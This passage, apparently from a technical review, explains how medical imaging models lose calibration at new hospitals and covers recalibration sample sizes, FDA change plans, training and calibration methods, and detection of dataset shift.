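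where $p_i$ is the correct probability for image $i$. An X-ray with a probability of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.30 adds 0.21. Thousands of obviously healthy X-rays therefore contribute little, and for a rare disease the precision depends mainly on the number of positive images.

The next table assumes that 6% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, that the AUC is 0.84, and that the logits of diseased and healthy patients follow normal distributions with equal variance. Each margin is half the width of a 95% interval. The last column shows how the uncertainty in the intercept affects the score of an image whose correct score is 0.20.

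| Labelled X-rays | Expected positives | Margin for the intercept | Margin for the slope | Range for a score of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | ±0.90 | ±0.71 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| 500 | 30 | ±0.40 | ±0.32 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 60 | ±0.29 | ±0.22 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| 2,200 | 132 | ±0.19 | ±0.15 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

With 100 X-rays, refitting could easily make a well-calibrated model worse. About 30 positives are enough to detect and roughly correct a large error in the intercept, but a useful estimate of the slope requires more than 100 positives. The figures for six positives are rough because the approximation is poor in such small samples.

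These numbers broadly agree with published advice. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating the model's calibration slope to within 0.15 requires 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate, and estimating it to within 0.10 requires 2,137 patients.

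Riley and colleagues calculate the sample size needed to test a model, not to update it, but refitting estimates the same intercept and slope, so the same margins apply. When Riley and colleagues simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated model with 100 patients each, the observed frequency at a predicted risk of 0.9 ranged from about 0.6 to 1.

Sharma and Tapadiva's results with few labels look much more encouraging. A temperature fitted on four labelled target images cut the average ECE from 0.35 to 0.17, and 32 images cut it to 0.09. They were estimating only the temperature, and the initial error was so large that a crude correction helped a lot. A sample of 32 X-rays with a disease rate of 6% would contain about two positives, and 14% of such samples would contain none.

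A hospital can save labelling work by using the scores to choose which images to label. If it labels extra X-rays with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the relation between score and disease stays the same, so the regression remains valid as long as a straight line fits on the logit scale. Adding X-rays because they are known to show disease would raise the intercept and make the corrected scores too high.

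The hospital also needs separate images to test the corrected scores, because on the images used for fitting they always have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, however poorly calibrated they might be for later patients.

### Late diagnoses and repeated checks

A radiology report is usually available soon after a chest X-ray, but a cancer may not be diagnosed until months or years after a scan. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cancers within six months, regardless of the model's score. A hospital that counts all undiagnosed patients as healthy at six months will record cancer in only 30% of the patients whose true risk is 50%. If it knows from past cases that 60% of cancers are diagnosed by then, it can correct for the missing diagnoses.

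The problem is harder to correct when the model affects how soon patients are diagnosed. Doctors might order biopsies quickly for flagged patients and find 90% of their cancers within six months, compared with 30% among unflagged patients. If the true risks are 50% and 5%, the rates in the six-month labels will be 45% and 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would then appear to have a calibration slope of about 1.35, and refitting it to these labels would make its scores too extreme.

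In a silent trial, the model scores every image, but nobody treating the patients sees the scores, so they can't affect who gets a biopsy. Diagnoses still take time to arrive. If the hospital waits two years for complete follow-up, the labels may describe images from scanner software it has since replaced.

Repeated checks have the same problem. A hospital that labels 200 random X-rays a month, 6% of them positive, needs 11 months to collect 132 positives. If it refits the intercept every month on about 12 positives, the margin is ±0.64, so the odds behind every score could rise or fall by a factor of almost two even though nothing at the hospital has changed. Keeping the existing correction until new labels clearly contradict it would avoid most of this noise, but the hospital would react more slowly to a real change.

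### One model for all hospitals or a test at each

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for models that work everywhere or to accept that each hospital must test and adjust the models it uses. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) take the second view in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation, a test on data from outside the development setting, usually covers a few datasets that researchers chose because they were available. Youssef and colleagues argue that passing such a test doesn't establish that a model is safe at another hospital or will stay safe there.

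They propose testing a model on local data before each installation, then running a silent trial, adjusting the model to the local data and retesting it at intervals. As an example of a change in approach, they cite a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a hospital records software company. After the model's local performance was criticized, Epic announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

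Part of their argument concerns models whose inputs reflect how a hospital operates. They think a model that predicts readmissions should not work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care differs so much between them. This applies less to an image classifier, since a collapsed lung is the same condition everywhere, but images also carry traces of local practice, such as the use of chest drains and portable scanners. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give reasons that apply to both kinds of model: patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

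One argument for models that transfer is the cost of local labelling. Few small hospitals could label 2,200 X-rays for one finding, let alone repeat the work for ten findings every year. Local adjustment can also teach a model local errors, which is why Cohen and colleagues advised against fine-tuning on a hospital's own data. If every hospital has its own version, a fault in one may be hard to notice. *From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical prediction research, calls external validation essential for any tool that hospitals will use outside the place where it was developed. It also accepts that no tool is ever fully validated and that tests must continue as patients and care change.

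A compromise is to match the test to the intended use. According to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a hospital that builds a model only for itself may not need to test it elsewhere. It should still test the model on later patients and run it silently before the scores influence care. Testing at several institutions becomes important when others will use the model.

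The two kinds of evidence also work better together. Suppose tests at many hospitals show that the calibration intercept averages 0, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ between hospitals. A new hospital then estimates its own intercept with a standard error of SE. If both vary roughly along bell curves, the best correction is the local estimate multiplied by

$\dfrac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$

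With 30 positive images, the standard error in the pneumothorax example is 0.21. The hospital should apply only about half of its estimated correction if hospitals differ little ($\tau=0.2$), because much of the estimate is probably noise, but 96% of it if they differ a lot ($\tau=1$). External validation at many sites is therefore useful even if every hospital will recalibrate, and small hospitals can use the resulting estimate of $\tau$ to judge whether a few labels are enough. One or two outside hospitals are too few to estimate $\tau$ usefully.

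### What the FDA's change plans allow

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for specified future changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's final *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a version from December 2024.

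Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* summarises the three parts of a plan for changing a device. The manufacturer describes the changes, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including bias. Updates may be automatic or manual and may apply to all devices or only those at one site, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

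Local recalibration fits this format well. A plan could state, for example, that the manufacturer will refit the intercept and slope at each hospital once it has 130 positive images, test the result on separate patients and keep the old version if the new one misses a set standard. The FDA would still have to accept the details. A plan to "improve the model with local data" would probably be too vague, since the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, as the US law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. The manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that is not in the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

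The guidance is nonbinding, and a plan lets a manufacturer make changes but does not ensure that any hospital gets a local correction. Separate FDA guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. On 1 October 2026 the agency listed it among the documents it aims to finalise in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

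## Training and calibration choices that hold up better across hospitals

Until a hospital has its own labels, a model's calibration there depends largely on choices the developer has already made, such as the training loss and the images used for calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks to compare these choices.

For each task they trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, or five if the task was medical. They repeated this with five training losses, then applied ten calibration methods to the trained networks. Four tasks used photographs and drawings of animals, objects and scenes. The others were medical:

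| Task | Training images | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density, four grades | 169,758 mammograms from one type of scanner | Five other scanners, and a second image type from the original scanner |
| Chest X-ray, any finding or none | 129,732 from CheXpert | 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 35,126 from EyePACS (US) | 1,744 from Messidor (France) and 3,662 from Aptos (India) |
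| Tumour in a lymph-node patch | 272,192 from three Camelyon17 hospitals | 119,958 from the other two hospitals |

The researchers measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score on held-out source images and on images from new sites. They fitted every calibration method without labels from those sites.

### Changing the training loss

Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values. With $C$ classes and a smoothing strength $\lambda$, the new label is

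$\tilde y=(1-\lambda)\,y+\dfrac{\lambda}{C}$

Roschewitz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, so for a yes/no finding the labels become 0.975 and 0.025. The loss for a diseased image is then lowest at a score of 0.975, which is a logit of 3.7, and larger logits no longer reduce it. The drawback is that this biases scores towards 0.5. If 2% of a group of similar images show disease, the best score under this loss is 0.044, more than twice the true frequency.

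Entropy regularisation keeps the labels unchanged and rewards uncertain predictions by subtracting a multiple of their entropy, $\alpha H$, from the loss. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value used in the study, the logit of an image that is always easy to classify stops growing at about 10, a much looser limit than label smoothing imposes.

Focal loss reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

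$L=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$

With $\gamma=3$, the loss on an image is an eighth of its usual value at $p=0.5$ and about a ten-thousandth at $p=0.95$. Making a confident correct prediction more confident therefore barely reduces the loss. The version in the study uses $\gamma=5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma=3$ otherwise.

Before any further calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. It halved the ECE on two of the photograph tasks compared with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither technique alone was as consistent. The reason is unclear, because adding the entropy term to label smoothing lowers the best score for an easy diseased image only from 0.975 to about 0.964. The benefit may come from how the networks treat harder or unfamiliar images, which this calculation doesn't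 cover.

Once the researchers had calibrated the networks, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Accuracy was similar across the losses. A developer who plans to calibrate a network after training therefore has little reason to change the loss. If calibrating after training isn't possible, the developer could combine the two techniques.

Penalties during training have also had some success in segmentation, where a model outlines a structure instead of classifying the whole image. In *Confidence-Calibrating Regularization for Robust Brain MRI Segmentation Under Domain Shift*, Khan and Syed (2025) penalised confident errors and reliance on unstable features while training the last part of a segmentation model. When they trained on Siemens brain scans and tested on GE scans, the ECE was 5.2% with the penalties and 8.6% without them. But the model without penalties also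 had an ECE of 8.6% on the original validation scans, so the change of scanner doesn't seem to have caused its miscalibration. During testing, they also gave the models a point at the centre of the true tumour outline, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

### Adding unrelated photographs to the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the labelled source images on which developers fit a temperature. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. They added about one for every ten source images, or roughly 2,300 for the chest X-ray task.

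On all eight tasks, the calibration methods that used textures gave the best calibration under shift, whatever the training loss. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as a more elaborate method designed for shifted images. The textures helped whether or not they resembled the task's images in the network's feature space.

For temperature scaling, part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. In the earlier example, every logit was 3 or −3, and a temperature of 1.5 lowered the network's confidence to 0.88 to match its accuracy. Now add one texture for every ten validation images, also with logits of 3 or −3. A texture labelled 0.5 counts as a prediction that is right half the time, so the target confidence becomes

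$\dfrac{0.88+0.1\times0.5}{1.1}=0.845$

and $T$ rises to about 1.8. If accuracy falls to 75% at another hospital, the network is overconfident there by 9.5 percentage points instead of 13. At the original hospital it is now underconfident by 3.5 points.

A single temperature applies to every image, so it can't lower confidence only on images that look unfamiliar. The textures can only raise $T$, which lowers confidence on every image. This helps if the network would otherwise be overconfident at the new hospital, but it would make an underconfident network's calibration worse. Because the textures only raise $T$, they don't need to resemble medical images. The other calibration methods may have improved for the same reason, since none did significantly better than temperature scaling once all had textures, but this is a conjecture.

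Photographs of textures don't show how much accuracy will fall at hospital B, so the 10% share is better understood as a safety margin that happened to suit the shifts in this study. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best share varied between tasks, and they chose 10% after comparing its effects on source and shifted images. The gains may therefore be somewhat smaller on new tasks. It would be useful to compare this method with raising every fitted temperature by a fixed percentage, without textures.

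For chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph-node patches, calibration methods that did better under shift tended to have a higher ECE on source images. Using such a method would make probabilities less accurate at the source hospital in order to improve them at other hospitals, which is hard to justify if the developer could give each hospital its own temperature.

Camelyon17's validation patches share slides with its training patches, which may also explain part of the lymph-node result. A temperature fitted on the validation patches would probably be too low even for new patients at the same hospitals, and textures would partly correct that error.

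A statistical test found that using textures made a difference across the eight tasks, but it counted each pairing of a network design with a task as a separate observation, even though all six designs for a task used the same images. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be if the observations were independent. The improvement is still hard to dismiss because it appeared on every task.

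### A separate temperature for each image

Energy-based calibration tries to lower confidence only where the network is likely to be wrong. It starts with the energy of an image's logits:

$F(z)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$

Larger logits give a more negative energy. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 have an energy of −3.2, while logits of 0.5, 0 and 0 have an energy of −1.3. The method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified source images, and another to those of misclassified source images and textures. It then assigns a lower temperature to images with energies typical of the first group and a higher temperature to those with energies typical of the second.

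In earlier tests on artificially degraded photographs, this method did better than its rivals, but it was also the only one that used unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods unrelated images too, in this case textures, the advantage disappeared. This fits the earlier finding that a network can give very large logits to images it misclassifies, which makes the energy of those images look like that of correct predictions.

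Density-aware calibration adjusts a model's confidence based on how far an image is from the source images. It measures this distance in several layers of the network, which might let it detect traces of the scanner that are no longer present in the last layer. It had mixed results on the medical tasks.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks, chosen at random from those they had trained for the same task. Under distribution shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members, whichever calibration method the researchers used. Using these ensembles requires running three networks on every image.

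Fitting a temperature for each ensemble member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than averaging first and fitting one temperature afterwards. On data from the training hospital, averaging first gave the lower ECE for mammograms, retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble's members lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. If three networks give scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, their average confidence is 0.87, but the ensemble's score is 0.73. Suppose each member has a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 88% at hospital A. The ensemble's mean confidence can't be above 0.88, but it is usually more accurate than its members, perhaps 91%. The ensemble is then underconfident by at least 3 points at hospital A, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence.

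The same reasoning may explain why textures often hurt ensembles. On mammograms, retinal photographs and lymph-node patches, adding textures to the calibration set tended to worsen an ensemble's calibration under shift, and worsened it even more on unshifted data. The ensemble's average confidence is already fairly low, and textures lower its members' confidence further, so the ensemble could easily become underconfident. This is a conjecture because the ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

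### Starting from a foundation model

Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when the latter used energy-based calibration with textures. The difference was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects the fine-tuned networks' higher accuracy. To check whether size was the cause, the researchers compared the same large network with and without pretrained weights. The pretrained version was better calibrated. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

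Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with a temperature fitted for each member before averaging, gave the best results overall. Textures still helped a single fine-tuned network.

Pretraining doesn't stop calibration from getting worse as accuracy falls. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ordinary photographs to classify skin lesions, then degraded the test images in 15 ways. ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including newer ones whose ECE had fallen on degraded photographs. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the newer designs did well on photographs because they had been pretrained on vast numbers of similar images. Few medical tasks have pretraining data that closely matched.

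### Why frozen blood-cell features did so much worse

In the blood-cell study, pretrained networks with newly trained heads had an average ECE of 0.35 on images from other microscopes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the good results for foundation models, because the two studies made different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, but they could still have been poorly calibrated.

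Sharma and Tapadiva also trained one ResNet-18 from scratch. Its macro-F1 was 0.255 on the MLL23 collection and 0.096 on Raabin, lower than any of the 15 pretrained networks. On Matek it scored 0.584 and beat ten of them. These figures measure classification rather than calibration, but they suggest that pretraining helped on blood cells too, though not enough, on at least two of the three collections.

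Part of the 0.35 may also come from the heads and their settings. Sharma and Tapadiva trained the heads on about 7,200 cells that the frozen features separated almost perfectly, which can inflate the logits. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology foundation models, the details of the head hardly affected comparisons of how well the models separated classes on familiar data, but they did affect comparisons of calibration. Penalising large weights more strongly reversed one difference in calibration between training with 1% and 100% of the labels.

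*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) recommends freezing a foundation model's features and training only the head to evaluate its uncertainty, partly because adjusting the whole network with cross-entropy risks making it overconfident. Freezing the features didn't prevent severe overconfidence under shift in the blood-cell results, though these don't show that fine-tuning would have done better.

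Accuracy results don't settle whether frozen or fine-tuned models transfer better. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a study in which frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of the pathology model UNI did about equally well on local data, but the frozen version did better on an outside cohort. In a study of CT scans, the fine-tuned model did slightly better with all the labelled data (a balanced accuracy of 0.804 against 0.779), but its performance dropped more than the frozen model's as the number of labels fell.

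The severity of the shift probably matters as well, since frozen features can work very well when the change is milder than it was for the blood cells. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, trained simple classifiers on frozen features from two pathology models to recognise nine types of bowel tissue. These classifiers were right for about 95% of patches from patients outside the training data. But the training and test collections had been through the same type of colour normalisation, and one Heidelberg institution had supplied tissue to both.

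The studies differ in the task, the part of the network trained, the amount of data and the size of the shift. Comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same network on the same shifted images, with the same calibration method, would give a clearer answer.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Some newer models are vision-language models, which read an image and a written instruction and answer in text. They have no classifier head for the task. When a user asks such a model how confident it is, it generates a number or a phrase such as "very likely" in the same way as the rest of its answer. Nothing guarantees that this stated confidence matches any probability inside the network.

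Sinhal and colleagues tested the confidence stated by two such models from Google, the general model Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned on biomedical data. They asked each model for a tissue type, a confidence from 0 to 100 and one sentence of reasoning, without giving it any labelled examples. The test covered 10,004 bowel tissue patches from one collection and 7,180 from another with different patients. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

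| | MedGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first collection | 40.6% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy, second collection | 35.2% | 30.9% |
| AUC of stated confidence, first collection | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| AUC of stated confidence, second collection | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| ECE before temperature scaling, held-out part of the first collection | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| ECE after temperature scaling, same patches | 0.106 | 0.146 |

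MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of the patches, so its confidence barely distinguished its correct answers from its errors. This problem was already present in the first collection, so the change of collection can't explain it.

Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE without making the confidences more informative. The researchers converted each stated confidence to a logit and divided it by $T$. A confidence of 0.95 has a logit of 2.9, and dividing a positive logit by any temperature keeps the confidence above 0.5. Since fewer than half the answers were right, the fit raised $T$ to 200, the highest value the researchers allowed. Every confidence then lay within 0.02 of 0.5, and the remaining ECE was little more than the difference between 0.5 and the accuracy.

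An intercept can move the confidence below 0.5. For MedGemma, fitting an intercept and a slope cut the ECE to 0.010, but the Brier score was still 0.240, the same as assigning every patch a confidence equal to the average accuracy. Gemma 3's confidence was more informative. A more flexible correction reduced its Brier score to 0.200, compared with 0.230 for a constant confidence.

The difference matters if a laboratory wants to send uncertain patches to a specialist. When the researchers set aside the 15% of patches in the first collection with the lowest stated confidence, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.4% on the remaining patches, while MedGemma's hardly changed. Neither model was accurate enough for clinical use.

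The wording of the instruction also affects the result. Asking MedGemma to lower its confidence when a patch was ambiguous changed its average confidence by less than 0.001. A restructured instruction with step-by-step rules raised the AUC of its confidence to 0.61 in the first collection and 0.65 in the second, but accuracy fell to about 27%. The researchers had originally chosen the instruction that classified best in a small pilot, but they couldn't tell from those results that the confidence would be useless. The study also can't show that medical tuning caused MedGemma's problem, because the researchers used a remote service that didn't identify the exact model versions.

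Comparing MedGemma's answers to several versions of an instruction was more informative than its stated confidence. Sinhal and colleagues gave it five versions for a sample of patches and weighted the results to represent the whole collection. In the first collection, all five answers agreed for 11% of patches, and 78% of those answers were correct. When at least three answers differed from the most common one, the most common answer was correct only 18% of the time. Most of this benefit came from including the restructured instruction rather than from changes in wording alone. The method also takes five queries per patch and produces a ranking rather than a calibrated probability.

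## Detecting a shift and deciding when not to rely on the model

However carefully developers train and calibrate a model, a hospital still has to notice when it stops working there. Monitoring involves four questions, which need different methods and lead to different actions:

| Question | A common method | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Is this image unusual? | Distance to source images in feature space | Have a person check the image |
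| Has the stream of images changed? | Two-sample tests on scores and features | Look for the cause |
| How accurate is the model now? | Average thresholded confidence | Keep, correct or switch off the model |
| Should this case go to a human? | A cut-off on confidence | Pass on the case |

Dombrowski and colleagues warn against confusing an odd image with a change in the stream of images. One odd image can appear when nothing else has changed, and the hospital then has to deal with that case rather than with the model. The stream can also change without any odd images, for example when the share of women among the patients falls from 44% to 25%.

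None of the four methods can detect a pure annotation shift, because it leaves the images, features and scores unchanged.

### Is this image unusual?

The search for images unlike the source data goes by the name of out-of-distribution detection. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, describe a simple version for skin images:

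1. A program computes feature vectors for about 2,000 source images and stores them.
2. For a new image, it finds the ten closest stored vectors and takes the median of the ten distances.
3. It computes the same median distance for $n$ other source images and counts how many of them, $m$, are at least as far out as the new image.
4. It calculates $p=(1+m)/(n+1)$ and flags the image if $p$ is below 0.05.

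With 1,986 images in the third step, a new image that is farther out than all but seven of them has a $p$ of 8/1,987, or 0.004. About 5% of ordinary source images have a $p$ below 0.05, so a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would get about ten alarms a day even if its images were exactly like the source images.

Distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how likely the model is to be wrong. A new scanner may move every image far perpendicular to $w$, the direction that determines the score, and set off alarms without changing any score. In the one-feature example, by contrast, many of the images that the model misclassifies at hospital B would raise no alarm.

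Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar gap between novelty and error in fetal ultrasound. Their main model recognised whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained networks to recognise the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group, and paired each of the four kinds of network with eight measures of uncertainty. The scanner networks were best at detecting images from another site and lower-quality images from less advanced machines in Africa.

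The researchers then used the same measures to decide which images the main model should skip. Uncertainty from networks trained on the main task generally worked better for this than uncertainty from the scanner networks. The researchers suggest that a classifier doesn't necessarily fail on images from a different dataset.

### Has the stream of images changed?

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent images with a reference set from the time when the model worked. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares their scores. At each score, it calculates the share of images in each group that fall below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of reference images but only 60% of new ones score below 0.1, for example, the gap at that point is 10 percentage points. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, a largest gap of about 7 points is significant at the usual 5% level.

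Feature vectors contain many numbers, so they need a different test. The maximum mean discrepancy starts from a similarity $\kappa$, which is 1 for two identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. It compares average similarities within and between the groups:

$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa}(\text{ref},\text{ref})+\overline{\kappa}(\text{new},\text{new})-2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{ref},\text{new})$

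If the averages within the groups are 0.60 and 0.62 and the average between them is 0.50, the result is 0.22. To judge whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles the images between the two groups many times and recalculates the value each time. The $p$-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give at least 0.22.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that tests on model scores and tests on network features detect different changes. The score test was better at detecting a change in the disease rate, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-rays, no more than the expected rate of false alarms. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests detected at least 80% with any trained network.

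The best features for detecting a shift came from networks trained without disease labels, because such training is less likely to remove traces of the scanner. But if the features have changed and the scores have not, the new scanner may be harmless, in which case the alarm gives staff work without preventing any errors.

A dangerous change can also be too small for either test to detect. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and a new scanner hides its signs in half of those patients. The model's sensitivity might fall from 90% to 45%, but only 1% of the images have changed, so the gap between the score distributions is at most one percentage point. A gap of that size becomes significant only with about 37,000 images in each group, and with that many images the test would also detect many trivial differences.

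### Telling a new disease rate from a change in the images

The right correction depends on the cause of the shift, as the example of UPA during an outbreak showed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two tests into a procedure that tries to name the cause without labels:

1. Compare scores and features with the reference set. Stop if neither differs significantly.
2. Estimate the new disease rate from the scores, and resample the reference set to match it.
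3. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the scores again as well. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift, and otherwise an image shift alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by varying the disease rate, scanners, sites or proportion of women in the test images, and repeated each test 200 times. The reference sets contained 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 1,000 exams for mammography.

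The procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 images (250 exams for mammography). For mixed shifts, accuracy averaged 85% with 1,000 images, but was only 77% when the scanner and disease rate changed together in PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection.

These results are consistent with the proof that the cause of a shift cannot, in general, be identified from unlabelled images. The procedure assumes that a change in disease rate leaves the appearance of diseased and healthy patients unchanged, and the researchers' resampling ensured this. At a real hospital, a rise in early disease could change both the disease rate and the appearance of diseased patients. The procedure does not include "manifestation shift" among its possible answers, and it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a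 new population. The researchers suggest adding patient data such as age and sex to help make that distinction.

A scanner that raises all scores may be the hardest case. In the second step, the higher scores could look like a higher disease rate, and resampling could make the score distributions match again. The features would still differ because of the scanner, so the procedure would report a mixed shift even though the disease rate was the same. The mammography tests probably contained few such cases, since most of the scanner changes had little effect on scores. Small samples cause another problem in the third step, because a difference can stop being statistically significant even though it is still there.

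### How accurate is the model now?

A two-sample test can show that images have changed but not how many errors result. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates the model's accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 880 of 1,000 labelled source images correctly. The method finds the confidence level that 880 of those source images exceed, say 0.71. It then counts how many of the hospital's unlabelled images exceed 0.71. If 790 of 1,000 do, it estimates the accuracy on the hospital's images at 79%.

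The estimate is correct if the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it, even if the model gets some images above the threshold wrong. The method sets the threshold so that these two numbers are equal at the source, and it assumes that they are also equal at the new hospital.

On ordinary photographs, the assumption often works well. For natural shifts of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues' estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for mean confidence. In the collection of living things, the average error rose from 4.2 points for varieties of a category that the network had trained on to 11.4 for new varieties. A hospital that sees new forms of a disease could have the same problem.

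Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that uses a genuine sign and a shortcut. Their estimate is correct when only the link between the shortcut and the label changes, for example because doctors use fewer chest drains. If the genuine sign becomes weaker, the estimate can be too high.

In the one-feature example, the method detects only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The model is 92% accurate at hospital A, where its confidence is above 0.68 on 92% of images. At hospital B, its confidence is above 0.68 on 89% of images, so the method estimates an accuracy of 89%, but the true accuracy is 75%.

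*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This cut the average error in estimated accuracy across three classification tasks from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. One task was to classify skin lesions from seven outside cohorts, and the other two used artificially degraded photographs.

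The final version of their tool, MOVAL, combines several estimates. Its results were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct. Accuracy is the least useful of these for a rare disease, since a model that misses every case can still be 98% accurate. The sensitivity average includes a task with 100 classes; on the photographs with ten classes, the error was 9.5 points.

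Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shifts. They tell users to check that neither the labelling rule nor the population has changed, and recommend a small labelled sample if the shift is severe.

### Should this case go to a human?

In selective prediction, the software acts on some cases and leaves the rest to a person. To choose a confidence cut-off, developers sort labelled images by confidence and, for each possible cut-off, calculate the share of images above it and the model's accuracy on those images. They then choose the lowest cut-off that gives the accuracy they want.

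In the one-feature example, a cut-off of 0.9 works very well at hospital A and badly at hospital B:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model handles | 75% | 71% |
| Errors among those cases | 2% | 15% |
| Cases that go to a person | 25% | 29% |

The doctors receive almost the same number of cases as before, so without local labels they would have little reason to suspect that errors among the automated cases had risen eightfold.

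### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, because a poorer model produces larger sets.

The method needs $n$ labelled images that the developers did not use for training. For each one, the program calculates how badly the model's output fits the true diagnosis, for example as one minus the probability of that diagnosis. To include the truth in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of cases, it sorts these values and takes number

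$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new image's set contains every diagnosis whose value is no larger than this one.

Take 19 labelled skin images and a target of 90%. Then $k$ is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the three largest values are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.80, number 18 is 0.62, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.38:

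| Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Melanoma |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Melanoma, mole |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Empty |

An empty set means that no diagnosis fits well enough, and software can pass such cases to a doctor.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The guarantee holds because the value is then among the first 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. An image from another hospital usually breaks this condition.

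With a 95% coverage target and a large calibration set from hospital A, the one-feature model's prediction sets would include every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 0.34. At hospital B, only 80% of the sets would contain the true diagnosis, and only 59% of those for healthy patients would.

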